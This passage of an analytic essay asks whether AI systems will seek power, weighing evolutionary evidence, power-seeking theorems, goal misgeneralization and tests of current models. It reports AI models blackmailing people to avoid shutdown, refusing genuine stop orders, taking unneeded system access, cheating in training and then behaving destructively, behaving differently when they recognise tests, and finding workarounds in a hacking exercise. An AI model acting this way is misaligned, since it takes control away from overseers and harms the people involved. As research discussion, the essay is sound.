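LeCun made a different argument about orangutans in the 2019 exchange. He said that useful subgoals must be much weaker than hardwired drives, since otherwise these clever animals would show some dominating behaviour. But if domination is useless to orangutans, as he told Perrigo five years later, they have no reason to adopt it as a subgoal, so their peaceful habits aren't evidence of how strong such subgoals are.

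But animals give much less support to the rest of the thesis. Bostrom's version covers many final goals as well as many situations. Natural selection acted on dominance in many situations, from forests to sea coasts, but it always favored the same result, fitness. Even survival mattered only as far as it served fitness, as in Boudry's examples of the honeybee that dies after stinging and the male mantis that the female eats after mating.

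Reproduction involves many smaller tasks, such as finding food, keeping allies and protecting young, and rank can help with most of them, which makes the evidence a little broader. But all these tasks involve competing with other members of the species for scarce things. A high-ranking baboon eats first partly because lower-ranking baboons have to wait. An AI system with the goal of proving theorems might have no such rivals. It might still want more computers, but we can't infer how many from the behavior of baboons.

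The evidence is also weaker if people act directly on a drive, because we can't then assume that careful reasoning would recommend what they do. A drive for rank can outlast its usefulness, as the taste for sugar has, so the ambition we see today may lead us to overestimate how useful power now is, even for reproduction.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, direct tastes make up for misjudgement, which suggests an error in the other direction. If human ancestors needed a drive to seek rank, they had probably been underrating what rank would bring, and a better planner would have sought it more often even without the drive. The drive is therefore a sign that power was once more useful than our ancestors realized, but because it persists, it can make people seek power when it no longer helps. Neither effect shows what an accurate planner with some other goal would do now.

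People who seek power without enjoying it are better evidence for the thesis. A nurse who hates meetings may stand for the hospital board because she wants a safer ward. LeCun told Perrigo that he had no desire to be anyone's boss. By 2026 he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company valued at $3.5 billion that builds a kind of AI he considers better than language models, but he may want the company only for what it can build. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment, most people would not pay for power over strangers when it served no purpose, although many of them presumably seek some authority at work.

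Such people have goals as different as safer wards and better AI, so their choices cover more of the range that Bostrom has in mind. But they are not a random sample of possible agents, because they all need food, money and other people's help, and they live under institutions that hand out budgets and authority. We also easily remember the nurse who joined the board and forget the nurses who improved their wards without joining it.

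### How far belief should move

Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, complained in a review of the 2019 exchange that none of the participants had realized they should be debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best course, given a particular environment and our beliefs about the agent's goals. The same approach helps to weigh the evidence from human drives.

Let *T* be the thesis that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Suppose someone thinks *T* has a 50% chance of being true, and then learns that humans have a drive for power. If *T* is true, such a drive is quite likely, so let its probability be 0.9. If *T* is false, a drive is still likely, because power could be useful for reproduction without being useful for most other goals. Let its probability then be 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of *T* is

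(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45/0.85 ≈ 0.53.

The discovery raises belief in the thesis from 50% to 53%, from 20% to 22%, or from 80% to 82%, depending on where one starts. The probabilities behind these figures are invented, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own. If a drive for power would have had only a 0.3 chance of evolving in a world where *T* was false, belief would rise from 50% to 75%. Defending a figure like 0.3 would require explaining why power would seldom have helped animals reproduce unless it also helped with most other goals.

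Finding that humans lack a drive for power would have been more informative than finding that they have one. With the original figures, a species like ours would lack the drive with probability 0.1 if *T* is true and 0.2 if it is false, so finding no drive would have lowered belief in *T* from 50% to 33%. Humans do have the drive, which is modest evidence for *T*.

The same calculation limits what the sceptics can conclude. An AI system has no evolutionary history, which removes one possible cause of power-seeking but doesn't make power any less useful to the system. The sceptics' argument should therefore lower our estimate of how likely an AI system is to love power, but barely change *T*.

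### From useful to catastrophic

Even if *T* were certain, it would not follow that AI systems will try to take over the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing AI risk.

| Thorstad's name | What it claims | His human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals | Money would help with many things he wants |
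| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power | Most people sometimes pursue money |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Very few people want to rule the world |

Thorstad grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals won't pursue one of them regardless of the harm to the others. Anyone who predicts catastrophe because power is useful also has to show that an AI system would care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

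Thorstad considers whether badly chosen goals could lead an AI system to disempower humans. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would have a goal its makers did not intend, but it would threaten nobody. The danger would come from a system that gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that valued something else so much that it outweighed everything. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give tumours to all living humans to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a system can understand an instruction sensibly, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

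### Counting goals

Natural selection tested only one goal, whereas a mathematical proof can cover many. In 2021, Turner and several colleagues proved that, in a certain class of simple environments, most possible assignments of reward favour keeping options open. An agent in their model moves between states, such as rooms, and receives a reward in each. They compare all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

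In a simplified case, a robot can either shut itself down for good or enter a building and stay in one of nine rooms. Each of these ten final states has a different value. Across all the possible ways to assign the ten values to the states, shutdown has the highest value in one-tenth of them. In the other nine-tenths, the robot does best by staying on.

Thorstad objects that we could reverse the result by adding what he calls Dreamland, a set of connected states that the robot can never leave once it enters, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If 90 Dreamland states replace the single shutdown state, the highest value falls in Dreamland in 90 shuffles out of 99, so most robots should choose to go there. If this works, the danger is easy to remove. If it fails because a sensible robot would see that one dream is much like another, then counting states was never a good guide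 to its behaviour.

A defender can answer that a robot with goals about the outside world gains nothing from a choice of dreams, but can affect that world by staying awake. So the theorem becomes more convincing once we assume something about what the agent cares about. Thorstad would probably agree, since he argues that no one can derive dangerous power-seeking without such assumptions.

He also doubts that we can learn much about actual agents by shuffling their values. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four acts are crimes, so three quarters of the ways of shuffling his values would make a crime his favourite option. Yet he was never 75% likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing did not give him values at random. Developers don't give AI systems values at random either, although they have much less experience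 training AI than parents have raising children.

### Agents close to absolute power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis but accepts that it has limits. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he answers an earlier version of Thorstad's case, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), with a more general definition of power, under which an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over possible outcomes. He then asks what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals except that it prefers some outcomes to others and acts to get the best result on average.

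Given two positions, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the one that offers everything the other does and something more. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get there. Survival is usually an example, because a living agent can do nothing, as a dead one must, or do something else.

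One person's power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so that all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. A baboon, however, can rise in rank only if another falls, which is a further reason not to treat the primate drive for dominance as a test of Tarsney's result.

Real choices rarely let an agent keep everything it had and gain something more. Tarsney proves that we can't always say which of two positions an agent would prefer without knowing more about its goals. His proof uses two positions that can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to one half, leaving the other three with a chance of one sixth each.

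| Chance of a good outcome | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent (three outcomes good, one bad) | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Agent that is hard to please (one outcome good, three bad) | 33% | 50% | 100% |

The easily pleased agent wants to be able to prevent a disaster, while the agent that is hard to please wants to be able to aim for its one good outcome. Neither position is simply more powerful than the other, so if we know only that an agent seeks power, we can't predict which position it will take.

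The last column of the table removes the difficulty. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent of this kind would prefer anything else to it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and relatively uninformative about agents in a world like the present human one. In our world, even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power. Seeking it is dangerous and means giving up things they may want, such as a quiet private life.

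The table also shows why some agents would not try to seize absolute power. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent with no chance of a good outcome. The hard-to-please agent, if it can rule out only one outcome, should try whenever its chance of success is above 33%. The easily pleased agent in the same position already has all it wants and should never try, however good its chances. The decision therefore depends as much on what an agent expects without seizing power as on what power would give it. An AI system with modest aims and reliable access to what it needs might have no reason to take the risk, even if it could probably succeed.

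It is a further question whether any AI system will come near absolute power. LeCun told Perrigo that if someone's AI behaved badly, smarter and better-behaved systems would take it down, as the police do with criminals. AI systems would then have many rivals, and Tarsney expects the thesis to predict little in that situation. Perrigo pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have if AI were freely available. LeCun answered that people in the United States can buy guns anywhere. His answer doesn't explain how the better-behaved systems would stay ahead.

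### Why few people want the world

Thorstad's comparison with humans is most persuasive at the last step of his table, since we know many people who want money and hardly any who want to rule the planet. He thinks most people would not want to rule it even if they could. But they can't, and people who know this have little reason to develop the desire.

Even if agents with a good chance of ruling the world would usually take it, we would expect to see very few people try, because very few have the chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of seeing so little ambition is 0.9 if such agents would usually take the chance and 0.99 if they wouldn't. Seeing it would then lower our belief that they would only from 50% to about 48%. On these figures, human restraint is about as weak a piece of evidence as human ambition.

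When the usual limits were absent, a minority in every country that Bain and Bongiorno surveyed chose the largest imaginary fortune, and many Hadza took everything they could in the anonymous token game. Taking banana chips or an imaginary fortune is very different from enslaving anyone, but these results suggest that much ordinary restraint depends on what people can get and who is watching.

People's scruples probably have an evolutionary history too. Boudry and Friederich mention that altruism can evolve when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour. If Boehm is right that our ancestors punished domineering men, that punishment may also have favoured restraint, so part of our reluctance to dominate could be an adaptation, just as part of our ambition could be.

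An agent without this history might have the same reasons to seek power and fewer reasons to hold back. Tarsney considers that an AI system might dislike seeking power, but thinks that if we know nothing about its values, it is just as likely to like it. Thorstad would reply that we do know something, because developers choose what to train their systems on and can teach them to care about people. The disagreement is then about how well developers can do this.

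The sceptics weaken their own first objection if they rely on human restraint. They warn against attributing an evolved primate's ambitions to a machine, but the same warning applies to the primate's conscience. If AI systems lack our drive for power because they have a different history, they may lack our reluctance to use power for the same reason, unless they acquire that reluctance in training.

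## Whether AI training could turn useful strategies into drives

Developers adjust an AI system repeatedly until it does well at whatever they reward, rather than writing ambition or restraint into it line by line. Natural selection also kept whatever did well. If it could turn seeking status as a useful strategy into a direct desire for status, training might likewise produce a direct desire for power.

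### How far training resembles selection

A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word in vast amounts of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Developers then reward the model for giving answers that people like and for finishing tasks, such as fixing a program.

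| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself | The network itself |
| What counts as success | More descendants | Accurate predictions, then answers people like and finished tasks |
| How often feedback comes | About once a lifetime | After every batch of predictions or attempts |
| Who sets the standard | Nobody | Developers, who choose the writing and the rewards |
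| Inspection and correction | Faults last until rival genes replace them | Developers can test a model, look inside it to some extent and retrain it |

Frequent feedback weakens the case that AI training would turn useful strategies into drives. Natural selection could not reward our ancestors after each meal for raising their fitness, so they evolved tastes that made eating rewarding. Developers can reward the result they want after every attempt, but this advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. A model that works on a project for weeks may get feedback only once, at the end, with little to show which of its thousands of steps helped.

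Developers can also reward the wrong thing. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Joar Skalse and colleagues call a substitute reward unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about people's ability to override AI systems, cites their proof that this condition is very strict. If an agent can behave in any way at all, including at random, a substitute is unhackable only if it or the true goal stays the same whatever the agent does, and an agent can't learn from a reward that never varies. The proof doesn't show how far a substitute will diverge from the true goal in practice.

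Because training changes the network directly, it also resembles the learning by which a person comes to love money. A learned reward, such as the poker chips that Wolfe's chimpanzees came to value, usually loses its value once it no longer leads to other rewards, because the animal keeps learning. But the numbers that make up a language model stay fixed after training, as the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Any attachment the model acquired in training could therefore last until developers retrained it, even if the attachment had become useless.

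Animals had motives long before they had much intelligence, but language models develop in roughly the opposite order. They have already learned a great deal about the world when developers start rewarding them for finishing tasks. A model that can infer when extra resources would help has less need for a drive to get them.

Developers can also look for unwanted drives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that researchers there can identify tens of millions of features inside a model that correspond to human concepts. They have begun to use these features to look for signs of power-seeking before releasing new models. But tests can miss bad behavior if a model recognizes them. One Claude model recognized some of its pre-release tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's network so that it treated a test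 as real, it behaved worse.

### Hot meals and sharper axes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work on AI safety, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI systems will acquire wants their makers never intended. An online supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, explains why they expect these wants to be persistent. They think companies will push AI towards problems such as curing cancer or ageing, which probably require an agent that keeps going after setbacks, decides what it needs to learn and runs its own experiments. Training on hard problems will therefore favour persistence. They believe this has already begun with o1, an OpenAI model trained to solve general puzzles. When the target of a hacking exercise failed to start, the model found another way to get the secret.

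Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Prehistoric people who kept pursuing a hot meal, a sharper axe or a popular friend had more descendants than people who sat idle. They wanted the meal for itself, and this desire was useful even though it only roughly matched what selection favored. Such a desire can stop serving its original purpose when people become clever enough to satisfy it in new ways, as they did when they invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to end up with similarly inexact wants, because developers grow these systems rather than build them part by part.

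An AI system probably does need persistence to solve problems as hard as curing cancer. But a system can be persistent without wanting the same thing from one task to the next. A good locksmith keeps working on a difficult lock without wanting to open every lock in town. Our ancestors had to eat every day, so a lasting appetite was useful to them. A model in training gets a different task each time, so training may instead favour a rule like "finish whatever the user asked for".

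Power might be an exception because it could help with nearly every task. Amodei describes the usual argument that a model trained to achieve many different goals will find that power helps with all of them and "generalize the lesson". It might then seek power for its own sake, or because it reasons in each new task that power would help.

Training could teach a model to seek power only if seeking power brought rewards, and many training tasks, such as proving a theorem, offer little power to seize. Even when a task does offer power, a drive to seek it might not be the best way to earn reward. As with seeking rank, if gains and losses are the same size, a drive beats case-by-case judgement only when the strategy helps more often than the agent judges correctly. If taking extra resources helps in 30% of training tasks and a model judges correctly in 90% of them, training would favour judgement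 over the drive. This would not make the model safe, because it would still take the resources whenever it judged that they would help.

### Keys, chests and mazes

The argument that training would favour judgement over a drive assumes that training finds the best arrangement, which it often doesn't. Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied what they call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong ..." (quoted in *The Veto Variable*). "Out-of-distribution" means in situations unlike those in training. In one of their examples, an early result from 2022 on a very simple system, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value collecting keys. According to Thorstad, where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

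Training could leave an agent wanting a useful thing for its own sake, much as a miser comes to want money for itself. In an invented example, an agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest takes one key. If there are three keys and ten chests, the agent needs every key it can find, so one that likes keys as well as chests earns the same reward as one that likes only chests. If there are instead ten keys and three chests, the agent that likes only chests stops after three keys, but the one that also likes keys goes on collecting them.

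Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how long such attachments last. They trained small agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, and retrained many of them to find a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even about objects they had never seen in training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs set aside for testing.

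After the second round of training, the agents still had some preference for features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents developed a weaker preference for the second goal's new feature than they otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the two rounds could therefore change the final preferences considerably. If larger systems behave the same way, developers might find it hard to remove an early preference for resources by training a model on something else. But these agents were trained only on pictures of mazes and had no information about the rest of the world.

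Thorstad makes a similar objection to the chest experiment. He argues that goals will misgeneralize less as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations, as happens with people. A language model has learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why it would be silly to hoard keys and ignore the chests. GPT-4o did so when he suggested this strategy.

A model may still pick up a key that has become useless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, although the prompt explained what keys were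 for. Three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another version, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs.

This failure was much milder than the chest agent's, since the model reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door. Arghal and colleagues had not rewarded the model for collecting keys, so its attraction to keys must have come from its earlier training. They suspect that it had learned there to associate keys with progress in games.

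### Motives learned from human writing

If a model can learn from human writing that keys are worth having, it might learn the same about power. Amodei argues that models acquire many humanlike motives, or "personas", in pre-training, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal. One of these personas could be hungry for power. He notes that some people enjoy the idea of being "evil masterminds" more than whatever the masterminds are trying to achieve. A model could acquire such a taste by learning to continue stories about ambitious people, without having gained anything from power itself. Its training data also includes many stories in which AI systems rebel.

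Researchers at Anthropic told a Claude model not to cheat, but trained it in real training environments where cheating was possible. After cheating, the model began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a "bad person". Nobody had rewarded this other behaviour, which seems to have come from associations between cheating and bad character. It went away when the researchers changed the instructions to invite cheating, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. They could correct it more easily than anyone could remove an inherited drive.

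Models also seem to have learned some of our concern with other people's opinions. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) is an interview with Johannes Eichstaedt and Aadesh Salecha, who gave language models a questionnaire with 100 personality questions. When a model had answered enough questions to recognize a personality test, or the researchers told it at the start, its answers became more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious. The shift was larger than they would expect in people. Salecha attributes it to human behaviour that the models learned implicitly. But a model can answer like a person who wants approval without wanting approval itself.

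Heylighen is reassured by the influence of human writing on AI. Authors usually recommend actions that their readers would find acceptable, so a model that imitates them will tend to give ethical answers. He thinks models have acquired human preferences without the inherited drive to compete for resources that makes people want wealth and power. Developers and customers select AI for usefulness, which he thinks favours flattery over domination. But history books and novels describe many seizures of power, and Heylighen mentions wars, coups and poisonings as products of the human drive for dominance. Amodei reports that when researchers told Claude it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the decision. Models from other developers often did the same. The models had no need to eat or reproduce, so the behaviour must have had another source,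 such as imitation or reasoning about a goal.

Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that no agent can consider everything that might help or hinder its goal. In chess, 60 turns with about 30 possible moves each allow about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. An AI system that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, nesting birds and so on without end. But an agent can see that money and allies help against most obstacles without listing them all. Deep Blue scored positions because it couldn't search every sequence, and a general preference for gaining resources might similarly spare an AI system from having to consider every obstacle.

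### Whether many motives would keep each other in check

Amodei thinks the usual argument for AI power-seeking wrongly assumes that a model will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On the adolescence of technology* (2026) that this misrepresents the argument, because power is as useful for a mixture of goals as for one, and especially useful to an agent that does not yet know what it will want. A commenter on the post quotes Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence with a hundred desires would act much like one with a single desire.

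Carroll's formula for saving shows how this could happen. The billionaire in that example desires both spending and wealth, but she saves about 99% of her money because the appeal of wealth fades more slowly. Adding more desires would not necessarily change that outcome. But the result depends on her maximizing a fixed formula, and Amodei denies that current models work that way.

Mowshowitz expects models to become more like maximizers as they improve, as people do when they become very good at something. A grandmaster plays closer to the best possible chess than a beginner, but is no more willing to harm an opponent to win. Getting better at a task need not weaken the values that limit how a person pursues it. Whether the same will be true of AI systems depends on how firmly training has established such values, which is hard to judge from a model's ability.

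### A more hopeful lesson from status

Most comparisons between evolution and AI training are warnings, but the human desire for status may be encouraging. If Tyre is right that selection gave people a desire for status itself, then an unguided process instilled an abstract goal that carries over well to new settings. AI developers, who choose the training material and correct mistakes, might be able to do the same, though Tyre doesn't conclude that it will be easy.

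The comparison is weaker if Byrnes is right that people inherit a liking for certain feelings and learn the rest. His proposed mechanism also relies on the brain's ability to represent another person's pleasure, so developers could not easily adapt it to an unrelated goal. A more basic difficulty is that status was only a means to reproductive success, so selection would have succeeded only in instilling a substitute goal. Similarly, an AI system that sought people's approval in every new setting might still deceive them whenever the truth was unwelcome.

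Developers teaching a system what people want can also mistake means for ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables or be eating them for some other reason. Common methods of learning goals from people's choices do not distinguish these cases, and the paper shows that the mistake can have very bad results in some environments. Likewise, if an accountant sought promotion only to earn money for her children, an assistant that watched her might keep getting her promoted even after the work had begun to harm her health.

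Anthropic describes the character it hopes Claude will have, and explains why, in a document called a constitution, and trains the model to fit it. Amodei says that training character this way generalizes surprisingly well to new situations, but that there is no way to be sure it will continue to do so. He runs the company, so independent tests would be better evidence.

### What tests of current models have found

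In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven advanced language models routine jobs managing a Linux computer, such as creating a user account. They defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting being stopped beyond what the job required. For example, a model might give itself full control of the computer while creating someone else's account.

The models completed 2,800 tasks. Another model flagged 51 cases of possible power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. Corrected estimates ranged from zero to 5.6% across the seven models, with six below 1.6%. Much of the highest score came from a model starting later jobs in its queue without being asked, which Azarm and colleagues regard as confusion more than ambition. Models acquired resources they didn't need less than 1% of the time on average. When the researchers explicitly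 told a model to seek power, the flagging model caught it every time, so the low rates were probably not due to missed cases.

Threatening to terminate models that failed too many tasks did not increase power-seeking overall. The judging model's estimates were 1% with the threat alone and 2% with no added pressure, a difference that could be chance. The rate was higher on tasks that took more turns, at 8.7% for 16 to 20 turns compared with 1.0% for five or fewer. Models may be seeking extra access when they get stuck, although confusion could also explain part of the increase.

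The results don't rule out stronger power-seeking tendencies elsewhere. Each task lasted at most 25 turns, which leaves little time for power to become useful, and newer models have since overtaken all seven tested. The power-seeking scores also left out some resistance to control that models sometimes showed. When the researchers sent an alert with the correct security code telling a model to abandon its work, one model refused about 40% of the time and another 60 to 70%. Both models' responses expressed doubt that the order was genuine. Refusing a fake order would have been sensible, but a person who urgently needed to stop the models would have had the same trouble whatever their reasons for refusing.

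The tasks also can't show whether the models wanted power for its own sake, because Azarm and colleagues designed them so that extra access would help. In a better test, similar to the grid with the useless key, researchers could offer a model more access or computing power that could not help with its task, and make sure it understood this. A model that sought power only as a means should ignore the offer, while one with a drive for power should often accept it. But a model that had merely learned to associate power with success might also accept.
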